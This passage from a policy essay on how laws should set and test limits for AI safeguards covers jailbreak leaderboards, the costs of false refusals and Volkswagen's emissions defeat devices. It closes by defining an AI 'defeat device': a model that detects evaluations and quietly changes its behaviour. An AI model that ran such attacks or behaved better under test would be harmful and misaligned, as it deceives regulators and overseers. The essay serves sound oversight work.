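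This rule forbids a known weakness and leaves the manufacturer to choose a replacement. Compliance happens in the factory or during set-up, so the owner has no recurring chore to avoid, and an attacker cannot put the shared password back. Manufacturers can also replace passwords with better login methods without breaking the law. The rule is narrow. An owner may still choose a terrible password, attackers can still exploit software flaws, and millions of older devices remain in use. But a regulator would have little reason to repeal the rule when attackers switch to other methods, because allowing shared passwords again would help attackers.

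### China's lists and pass rates

China prescribes safeguards for chatbots in more detail than any of these rules do. TC260-003, a technical document issued by its cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, set out how providers of public generative AI services should assess their own security. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but providers of many public services must file a security assessment with the authorities before launch, so they have good reason to follow it.

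The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. They include threats to state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy, so the scheme serves censorship as well as safety. The main figures below come from it. Its keyword list should be updated at least weekly, and its question banks at least monthly.

| Part of the scheme | Requirement | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, covering 17 of the risks | Prescriptive |
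| General test bank | At least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks | Prescriptive |
| Refusal test banks | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer | Prescriptive |
| Training data | At least 96 percent acceptable in a manual check of 4,000 items | Measured |
| Answers | At least 90 percent acceptable on 1,000 sampled questions | Measured |
| Refusals | At least 95 percent on 300 forbidden questions | Measured |
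| False refusals | At most 5 percent on 300 legitimate questions | Measured |

Officials can easily inspect the prescriptive parts by counting the entries and checking the dates. The parts are also easy to satisfy without improving anything, because a provider can add a few useless words each week, and a long list may still lack the word that matters. Chinese social media users had years of practice in writing around keyword filters before chatbots arrived. A modern classifier can recognise a forbidden request that contains no forbidden word. The document allows providers to use classifiers but requires them to keep the keyword list as well.

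The measured parts come closer to what a drafter wants to know. The cap on false refusals is particularly useful because it stops a model from passing by refusing nearly everything, and the questions it should answer include some on sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history. The other limits are loose. A model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which might be tolerable for insults but not for chemical weapons. The quotas are also set by topic, not by how hard the questioner tries, so a high score on plain questions is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Measured limits aimed at attackers, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, have to address jailbreaks directly. Because providers do not normally publish their assessments, outsiders cannot tell whether bypasses have become rarer.

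### When to name the measure

Naming a safeguard in the rule works best when the attack is already well known, the safeguard clearly stops it, and an inspector can easily check that the safeguard is in place. It is mainly useful for catching developers who have done too little. A rule might require every public chatbot to check its replies for help with chemical weapons, or forbid a developer to supply its model to other businesses with the safeguards off by default. Either requirement would stop a good deal of carelessness and copying of known attacks, but not a skilled adversarial user.

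Measures that depend on repeated cooperation from users tend to become less effective over time. Drivers had to keep touching the wheel and employees had to keep inventing passwords, and many learned to do the least that the system would accept. A rule that made chatbot users tick a box promising lawful use would weaken in the same way. The British ban avoids this problem because it relies mostly on the manufacturer. For AI, that favours measures on the developer's servers over promises and warnings on the user's screen.

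The rule should state what the safeguard must do and let the developer choose the component that does it. A developer required to "check every reply for forbidden help" can replace its classifier with something better, but one required to "maintain a list of 10,000 keywords" has to keep the list. The rule should also include a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse, like the one in Regulation 171, so that a developer cannot defend a safeguard with a well-known weakness by showing that it is switched on.

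The list of measures should also go in a technical annex that a regulator can amend, and each entry should expire after two or three years unless the regulator finds evidence that it still works. Scheduled tightening can't replace an expiry date, because it makes a measure stricter without checking whether it works. For passwords, it would have cut the 90 days between required changes to 60, and users would have chosen even more predictable passwords.

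## Setting a measured limit on how often a safeguard may fail

A measured limit lets the developer choose the safeguard and requires only that it work. The drafter must then decide what to count, how much of it to allow, and whose attempts to count. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

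The obvious measure is the *bypass rate*, the share of attempts in a defined test that get past the safeguard. Researchers usually call it the attack success rate.

### What a small rate allows

Suppose a safeguard lets through a fraction p of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

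1 − (1 − p)^N

A persistent user can still defeat a safeguard that meets a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000. Someone with a simple script can send 1,000 messages in an afternoon.

A drafter can also use the formula in reverse to choose a limit. If a regulator expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a chemical weapon, and will accept a one-in-twenty chance that at least one succeeds, the limit should be about one failure in 19,500 attempts.

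Someone must then show that the safeguard meets the limit. Suppose a tester makes n attempts and none succeeds. If the true bypass rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough attempts to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives 2,995 attempts without a success. The "rule of three" approximates the number as n ≈ 3/p. A limit of 1 in 19,500 would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

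The rule also has to assign the burden of proof. A safeguard that fails once in 2,000 attempts has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it would let through at least one of 3,000 test attempts, and so fail the test, about 78 percent of the time. If the regulator instead had to prove, with the same confidence and number of attempts, that a safeguard exceeds the limit, a safeguard with twice the allowed failure rate would pass about 60 percent of the time. Larger tests reduce both errors but cost more.

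These calculations assume that the test is a random sample of the attempts the safeguard will face. That assumption fails with adversarial users, because they drop methods that fail and repeat those that work. For example, two safeguards might both fail on 0.1 percent of test attempts. The first fails by chance on one attempt in 1,000, whatever the method, so an attacker needs about 1,000 more attempts for each additional answer. The second stops 999 methods and always fails against one other. Once somebody finds and shares that method, the bypass rate among the people who use it is 100 percent.

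*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the two models with four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models almost completely resisted attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, so both would have scored nearly perfectly on a test made up only of those attacks. Most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model over repeated attempts.

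### What a filter costs honest users

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks are legitimate. Suppose 1,000 out of 10 million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and refuses 99,990 legitimate ones, or about 100 false refusals for each harmful request stopped.

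| Share of legitimate requests blocked | False refusals | False refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99,990 | 101 |
| 0.1 percent | 9,999 | 10 |
| 0.01 percent | about 1,000 | 1 |

Suppose the developer raises the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the stricter setting doubles the false refusals. The filter stops nine more harmful requests, with about 11,000 extra false refusals for each one. Preventing a chemical attack may justify that many false refusals, but preventing an insult hardly would.

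Applying the filter to fewer requests helps more than tuning it. If the developer could first pick out 100,000 requests about hazardous chemistry that included all 1,000 harmful ones, the original filter would wrongly block 990 harmless requests, one for each harmful request it stopped. The mistaken refusals would then fall on chemists and students instead of on everyone, which is fairer only if they have a way to get refusals reversed.

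A limit on bypasses therefore needs to be paired with a limit on false refusals. Scale AI, which evaluates AI models, does something similar on its FORTRESS leaderboard, which shows a model's risk score next to a score for refusing harmless requests. The rule must define which legitimate requests count toward the false-refusal limit. A 5 percent cap like China's may be reasonable for a bank of deliberately sensitive questions, but across the 10 million requests above it would allow half a million false refusals. Testers should also measure both rates on the same configuration, or a developer could use strict settings for one test and lenient ones for the other.

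### Time to the first bypass

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert work, using a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

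The two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so a standard based only on the best attack's bypass rate would have given both systems the same score and shown no improvement. Time to the first bypass captures the improvement and also accounts for attackers who adapt, because the expert is free to change methods.

The measured time depends on who the expert is, what they already know and how much access they have. A single search gives only one measurement, and a lucky guess could cut it from 7 hours to one. The institute expects a novice to take far longer, but novices can copy an expert's results.

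A long jailbreak time for one kind of misuse doesn't show that the whole product is well protected. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, one of the institute's researchers, gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By the end of 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A regulator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will have better safeguards, so each release needs its own test.

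### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The cost to find a bypass measures the search in money instead of time. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, published the most detailed attempt so far to measure this cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four current models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

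They collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half stated a harmful purpose more openly. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it did so again, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain.

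| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a random sample can badly understate the risk from a skilled attacker. But random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with five domains, so a low-effort random test was a good guide to where an expert would do best.

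Results also varied within models. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. The expert's combinations produced ten for biology in the older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no better in the other four domains. Two other older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none at all.

#### The grader's mistakes

An AI model graded the answers, and the researchers compared its grades with human labels on 600 of them. The model wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks. The false alarms matter little for a 75 percent criterion, but they would make a strict limit unusable. At that rate, 3,000 harmless answers would produce about 69 false alarms, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows none, so people would have to review every flagged answer.

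The missed jailbreaks matter a good deal for the 75 percent criterion. If the misses fell evenly, a technique that worked every time would score only about 76 percent. In biology, where the grader missed a third, it would score 67 percent and not count as universal. The misses can't be quite that even, since the grader passed ten biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and the biology figure rests on just 60 real jailbreaks. Still, a technique probably had to work well over 75 percent of the time to count as universal, and some of the counts of zero may be too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted, but argue that the errors do not change the ranking of the models.

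The criterion is lenient even with a perfect grader. If a technique obtained 53 of the 72 forbidden answers in a domain, it would fall just short of 75 percent, and the model's score would still be zero.

#### What the prices mean

The prices of $58 and $278 are averages, the researchers' spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and counting near-copies of one idea separately would understate the cost of each discovery. An appendix therefore estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak by multiplying the price of one attempt, the number of combinations tried before a success, and the number of attempts per combination. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, tries each combination on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about 100.

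On these assumptions, the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. If the attacker skips the quick trial and tests every combination in full, the ranges rise to $719–$954 and roughly $1,900–$6,200. If the law required a jailbreak to cost at least $1,000, Gemini would fail under the first assumption and pass under the second. The ranking of the models held under every assumption the researchers varied, so these prices are much better for comparing models than for setting a legal minimum in dollars.

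Under a dollar limit, a developer could also double its measured security by doubling its prices, because the estimate counts what the attacker pays the developer for access to the model and leaves out labour.

FAR.AI reports a jailbreak cost of more than $14,200 per domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is a lower bound, not a price anyone paid for a jailbreak. It comes from the rule of three, which also turns 3,000 attempts without a safeguard failure into a limit of 1 in 1,000, and it would rise if the researchers tried more combinations without success. Grok 4.5 has the same figure for biology. The number therefore reflects the size of the test at least as much as the strength of the safeguards, and it applies only to someone searching the same pool of combinations at random.

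#### Attacks that adapt

FAR.AI excluded attacks that repeatedly query the model and adjust to its answers. Timm and colleagues explain that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost too much to run across thousands of combinations and requests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack of this kind that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

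The exclusion probably explains much of the difference between FAR.AI's zeros and the institute's results. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

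These results do not contradict FAR.AI's. The institute had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it knew more about the system than an ordinary user does, and OpenAI may have fixed some weaknesses before FAR.AI ran its tests. But a regulator who saw only the zeros would have badly overestimated how long GPT-5.6 could withstand a well-informed expert.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a proposed rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. FAR.AI asks developers to deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no one can reliably use a known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds to get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard relies on defences that other developers have described publicly and already use, so no developer can claim that compliance is impossible.

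According to FAR.AI, a model that fails the test has a weakness that competitors have already shown how to fix, while one that passes has only resisted the attacks in the test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

That is a sensible use, because procurement officers need a way to rule out the worst products. A failed test gives them one, though passing doesn't prove that a product is secure. The text would need work before it could serve as a statute. "Reasonable", "easily discovered" and "reliably" would all invite litigation, and the 75 percent figure comes from the test method, which FAR.AI intends to revise. A law would have to say which version of the method applies and who may change it.

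The scores also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appear, but the July results don't cover later ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute was testing by September.

### Measuring the drop under attack

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compares a model with itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight systems, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The requests covered eleven kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation, and the results cover eleven attacks. Each attack consisted of a single message. The benchmark's main figure is the *Resilience Gap*:

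Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, but three models are too few to support a general claim about size. MLCommons ran an earlier release on 39 models, and all of them performed worse under attack than in ordinary safety testing.

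Testing the same requests with and without a jailbreak shows how much of the failure comes from the jailbreak and how much was there already. But the gap between the two failure rates would make a poor legal limit. A model whose rate of unsafe answers rises from 30 to 31 percent under a jailbreak has a gap of 1 point, while one that rises from 1 to 9 percent has a gap of 8 points, even though it is much safer with or without the jailbreak.

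Three of the larger models had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the disguised request, and grading errors. Their AI graders tended to classify safe answers as unsafe, the opposite of FAR.AI's main problem. Maple and colleagues also warn that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless, so they recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

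Another weakness of using an average over eleven attacks as a limit is that an adversarial user will settle on the attack that works best. The benchmark fits better inside a management-based rule. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes this use for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They would set their own target for the gap, add safeguards, and test again.

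### The argument that no set of safeguards is complete

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev argues that a limit of zero failures is unachievable. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, the agency that publishes the American password guidelines. His proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

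1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Take the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can produce this prompt". There are only finitely many programs that short, and each produces at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose that a safeguard could prove the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that one, and print it.
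4. The search program needs only about log₂ n bits plus a fixed amount, which is far less than n when n is large. A short program would have produced a prompt that no short program can produce. This is a contradiction, so the safeguard can never prove the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes that every set of safeguards will fail to stop some prompts. Vassilev also gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length.

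The last step is weaker than the rest. The safeguard cannot prove a statement about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, but that statement is not about whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. For example, a filter that blocked every message would be a finite rule that no prompt could get past. The conclusion is plausible for safeguards that must also let useful requests through, but the UK institute's record of breaking every system it tested is better evidence for it than the theorem.

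Even if the theorem proves everything Vassilev wants it to, it is little help to a drafter choosing a limit. It doesn't establish a bypass rate or the cost of finding a bypass, and a jailbreak that takes a century to find is not much of a threat. Vassilev says that adding rules against newly found attacks makes the attacker's job harder. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of the proof, he describes the goal as a state in which finding new exploits costs more than attackers can afford. He recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparation to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. His position supports a limit based on the effort an attack requires, together with a duty to keep testing, and weighs against any law that requires a developer to "prevent" all bypasses.

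### The argument from crash tests

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, object to measured limits on different grounds. Regulators can certify a car from a few crash tests because physics lets them predict how it will perform in other crashes. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. No comparable theory lets regulators use a language model's answers to test questions to predict its answers to other questions.

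Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In a small test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it will tell a child how to build a bomb if the child's request leaves the word out. A bigger test would remove this coincidence, but they argue that others would remain, and that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes will end up fitting it to those coincidences.

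A pass does not carry over to attacks unlike those in the test, but the claim that a benchmark of any size gives no reliable information about future behaviour goes too far. Random sampling supports conclusions about similar cases without any theory of causes, which is how pollsters can estimate a vote without understanding the voters. Jailbreaks are harder to predict because attackers look for dissimilar cases. FAR.AI's results illustrate both points. Random tests predicted where an expert would succeed against the two weaker models, but a zero success rate for fixed attacks did not predict how the UK institute's experts would fare against GPT-5.6.

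Their argument is also weaker when a system fails a test. A car that collapses at 50 km/h is unsafe under any theory, and so is a chatbot that answers 54 of 72 requests for help with explosives. A regulator can act on such a failure without claiming that the chatbots that passed are safe.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose replacing certification with two tiers. A human must oversee every decision where a malfunction would have grave consequences, and users get a warning label in all other cases. They designed this scheme for systems that malfunction, and it works poorly when users want the forbidden output. No company could have a person approve every reply from a public chatbot, and a warning label will not deter someone seeking help with a bomb.

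### Writing the limit

For the gravest harms, the limit should be the amount of effort needed to defeat the safeguard. A rule might require that qualified testers, who can adapt their attacks, fail to find a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons within 40 hours each. The 40 hours is only an example, but a limit of this kind can be set without knowing the bypass rate among real attackers, which nobody knows. The rule has to specify the testers' skill, tools and access, because each can change the result more than switching models would.

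The standard should also require testing by several independent teams. If a typical team would find a jailbreak half the time, one team's failure to find one is weak evidence. Five teams would all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

A bypass rate remains useful as a first test because it takes little effort, and a regulator can repeat it at every release to catch developers who have left known attacks open. The limit should apply to each technique separately, so that averaging doesn't obscure one reliable jailbreak among a thousand that fail. It should also depend on the harm. A model should fail if a technique obtains a third of the forbidden answers about chemical weapons, even though that technique falls far short of FAR.AI's definition of universal.

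## Keeping the compliance test from being gamed: Volkswagen and after

A limit on bypasses is of little use if the product performs better in the test than in use. Carmakers have been able to program cars to do this since computers began to control engines, because they know exactly what the official emissions test involves. The United States and the European Union ban *defeat devices* in almost the same words, but for years only the American ban had much effect.

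### The definition, piece by piece

The American text defines a defeat device in two steps. It first defines an *auxiliary emission control device* as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission controls. Such a device is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless an exception applies. EU Regulation 715/2007 combines the two steps in one definition. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016), in *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, call the differences in wording "minute and immaterial".

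| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Any element of design that senses a parameter such as temperature, speed or gear | The same |
| What it is for | Activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating part of the emission control system | The same |
| Effect | Makes the system less effective in normal operation and use | The same |
| Exception for conditions already in the test | Yes | Yes |
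| Exception for protection | Protecting the vehicle against damage or accident | Protecting the engine against damage or accident, and safe operation of the vehicle |
| Exception for starting the engine | Yes | Yes |
| Exception for emergency vehicles | Yes | No |
| Duty to disclose auxiliary devices | Yes, when applying for approval | No explicit procedure in the original rules |

The exception for conditions already in the test is harmless, because if the controls weaken during the test, the result will include the extra pollution.

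Neither definition requires the device to recognise the test or the regulator to prove that the maker meant to deceive anyone. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* defines an "element of design" to include software, calibrations and "the results of systems interaction", so a maker can't defend itself by showing that no single component causes the problem. Small changes in wording can still matter a lot. An older American definition, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), covered only "normal urban" driving, which would have given a maker an argument for weakening the controls on the highway.

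The disclosure duty makes the American ban much easier to enforce. A maker applying for approval must list every auxiliary device, state what each one senses and controls, and explain why it is not a defeat device. If a device weakens the emission controls, the maker must justify it in detail. EPA can also test a car in any conditions drivers would normally meet. If EPA suspects that a design contains a defeat device, the maker must show that the design does not weaken the emission controls unnecessarily, and must explain its algorithms on request.

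For cold weather, EPA can infer a defeat device from emissions alone. It tests cars at about 20°F and at 68°F. For temperatures in between, it sets a guideline by drawing a straight line between the carbon monoxide limits at 25°F and 68°F. If those limits were 10 and 4 grams per mile, the guideline halfway between would be 7 grams. EPA may investigate a car that exceeds the guideline. If the car emits more carbon monoxide at these in-between temperatures than the cold standard allows, it automatically counts as having a defeat device. For some other pollutants, the rule creates only a presumption of a defeat device, which the maker can rebut with evidence.

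### From truck engines to Volkswagen

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government over 1.3 million engines. The engines passed the official test, but in steady highway driving their software switched to settings that saved fuel and produced up to three times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The makers agreed to civil penalties of $83.4 million, about $64 per engine, and also agreed to spend much more on cleaner engines and to meet limits outside the test cycle. West Virginia University developed portable equipment for checking those engines on the road.

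In 2014 the university published road tests of three diesel cars. The tests were commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that also published Muncrief and colleagues' comparison. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 generally stayed at or below it. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. Because cars of the same model run the same software, a gap this large in one car was good reason to suspect thousands of others, though three cars are far too few to estimate emissions across a national fleet.

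Volkswagen spent more than a year offering regulators technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted the truth only when the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. EPA's formal notice in September 2015 covered about 500,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Their software recognised the test from steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. A second notice, in November, covered about 85,000 cars with larger engines, whose software used a timer that matched the length of the test. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million vehicles worldwide, more than 8 million of them in Europe, had software similar to the first group's.

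Volkswagen at first denied that the software in the larger engines was a defeat device, but admitted that it had not disclosed the software as American law required. EPA could therefore prove a disclosure violation without having to show that the software was a defeat device.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, together about $7,350 per American car. This was on top of a 2016 settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly for buying back cars and offsetting the pollution.

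Guo, Parlane and Ryan, in *Regulatory compliance in the automobile industry*, model a carmaker's decision to cheat. Leaving out competition and innovation, suppose that complying costs C per car, that the regulator catches a cheat with probability q, and that a cheat who is caught must pay a fine F as well as the cost of complying. The expected cost of cheating is q(C + F), so cheating pays if

q < C / (C + F)

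If complying costs $1,000 per car, a fine of $64 per car deters only a maker who expects to be caught at least 94 percent of the time. A fine of $7,350 lowers that threshold to 12 percent. In the full model, competition makes cheating more attractive and can lead two firms to cheat when both would be better off if both were honest. Firms with little confidence in their ability to innovate are the most tempted to install a defeat device, which suggests that an AI regulator should scrutinize most closely the developers whose safeguards research is weak.

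### Same words, different enforcement

European regulators banned defeat devices in a 1998 directive, according to the European Commission's *EU legislation on passenger car type approval and emissions standards* (2016), but left enforcement to the member states. A carmaker could obtain approval from one national authority and sell throughout the Union. Muncrief and colleagues found that the EU rules had no explicit procedure for disclosing a device or claiming an exception, no authority responsible for reviewing such claims, and no criteria for deciding them. Member states also set their own penalties. In January 2016, seven years after the deadline for reporting these penalties to the Commission, a Commission document had information from only 18 of the 28 member states.

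Carmakers exploited the gaps. Volkswagen's representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law did not require manufacturers to declare software and did not forbid a car from recognising a test. They also argued that exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some exhaust back through the engine, was not part of the emission control system, although it was the main control on nitrogen oxides in most of the diesels concerned.

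Other manufacturers relied on the exception for protecting the engine. Renault said its system reduced exhaust recirculation below 17°C and above 35°C for this reason. The temperature in Paris is below 17°C about 83 percent of the time, so the supposed exception covered most driving there. Muncrief and colleagues also doubted the engineering justification, since a warmed-up engine runs at around 90°C whatever the weather.

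German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million vehicles, or about €93 per vehicle. That rate was much closer to the American penalties of 1998 than to those of 2017, though Volkswagen also compensated European buyers.

### The court closes the exception

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the engine-protection exception only in December 2020. Petitjean's *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal* reports that the court rejected Volkswagen's main argument, holding that software is an element of design and that exhaust gas recirculation is part of the emission control system. The exception covers only sudden and exceptional damage that creates an immediate danger while driving, so preventing the engine from ageing or clogging up does not qualify. Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles*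 (2021) adds that a device that improves performance in the approval test is illegal even if drivers occasionally get the same improvement on the road.

The next case concerned the update Volkswagen used to replace its illegal software. The German authority had approved the update, though it kept nitrogen oxides within the limits only between 15 and 33°C. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Software in diesel vehicles which reduces the effectiveness of the emission control* (2022) summarises the ruling. Temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe, so the update was in principle another defeat device. A maker can claim the exception only if no other technical solution existed at the time of approval. Even then, the device is illegal if it would operate for most of the year in normal driving, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

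In a third ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a carmaker remains liable to buyers even if an authority approved the car or the device itself (*A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability*, 2025). National courts may cap the compensation at 15 percent of the purchase price, as long as the capped amount is adequate for the loss.

The first two rulings give the exception a sensible scope, but they came 13 and 15 years after the regulation. A drafter could have put the same three conditions in the original text: the danger is immediate, there is no alternative, and the device does not operate for most of the year.

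### Repairing the test

Exclusions can narrow a broad rule about normal use. The American settlements of 1998 had already set "not-to-exceed" limits outside the test cycle, across a wide range of engine speeds and loads. But these limits had so many exclusions that EPA later found they covered less than 10 percent of typical truck operation.

American carmakers must also test cars that customers have driven for at least 10,000 miles and supply production vehicles to EPA on request. Both requirements help EPA check whether the cars on the road match the ones it approved.

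The EU added a test on public roads in September 2017, starting with new types of car. Portable equipment measures the exhaust while someone drives in ordinary traffic. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides and still pass. Even so, roadside sensors in European cities have since recorded much lower nitrogen oxides from diesels that had to pass the road test than from earlier diesels with the same laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. Since that limit did not change, the new test and the scrutiny that followed the scandal probably caused most of the drop.

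EU makers must now also disclose their emission strategies in two sets of documents, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle approval authority. In the first, they tell the approval authority about every *auxiliary emission strategy*, the European term for a temporary change to the normal controls. The second is available to third parties on request and should let an independent tester work out whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or a possible defeat device. The Commission publishes a yearly list of strategies that authorities have rejected, so a maker cannot easily take a rejected design to another country.

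The drafters also expected cars to detect the new test. If collecting data from a car's computer changes the car's emissions or performance, the law treats this as a defeat device, and the whole family of vehicles that the test represents fails.

When these reforms were still drafts, Muncrief and colleagues objected that access to software would not show whether an exception was justified. They wanted manufacturers to prove to independent experts before approval that each strategy was necessary and had no viable alternative. The court's later rulings supply part of that test. Euro 7 is now replacing the 2007 regulation and, according to the European Parliament's *Type-approval of motor vehicles and engines with respect to their emissions*, will cover all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027.

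### The five questions, for manufacturers

1. The ban treats the manufacturer as the adversary. It does nothing about owners who remove their controls.

2. The manufacturer's own engineers know first. Volkswagen ignored its duty to disclose, and outside researchers found the discrepancy before any regulator did.

3. The response was slow. The cars had been on sale for more than five years when the university published its results, and EPA's notice took another 16 months. The EU needed two years from the scandal to introduce its road test and five to get a ruling on the exception.

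4. Manufacturers pay for testing and penalties, and presumably pass on some of the cost. Owners lost value on their cars and did not always recover it. People living near busy roads had breathed the extra pollution for years, and no penalty could undo that.

5. Evasion probably fell in Europe, where the roadside measurements are much better evidence than anything available on owner tampering. They measure pollution, though, and cannot count the defeat devices that remain. The penalties of 1998 evidently did not deter Volkswagen.

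### Defeat devices in AI

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the concept to AI models. A defeat device in his sense has three elements:

1. a *discriminator*, which detects that an input comes from an evaluation;
2. a *concealed swap*, an undisclosed change in behaviour that depends on this detection;
3. a *gap* between the results in evaluation and in use, measured by the evaluation's own stated criterion.

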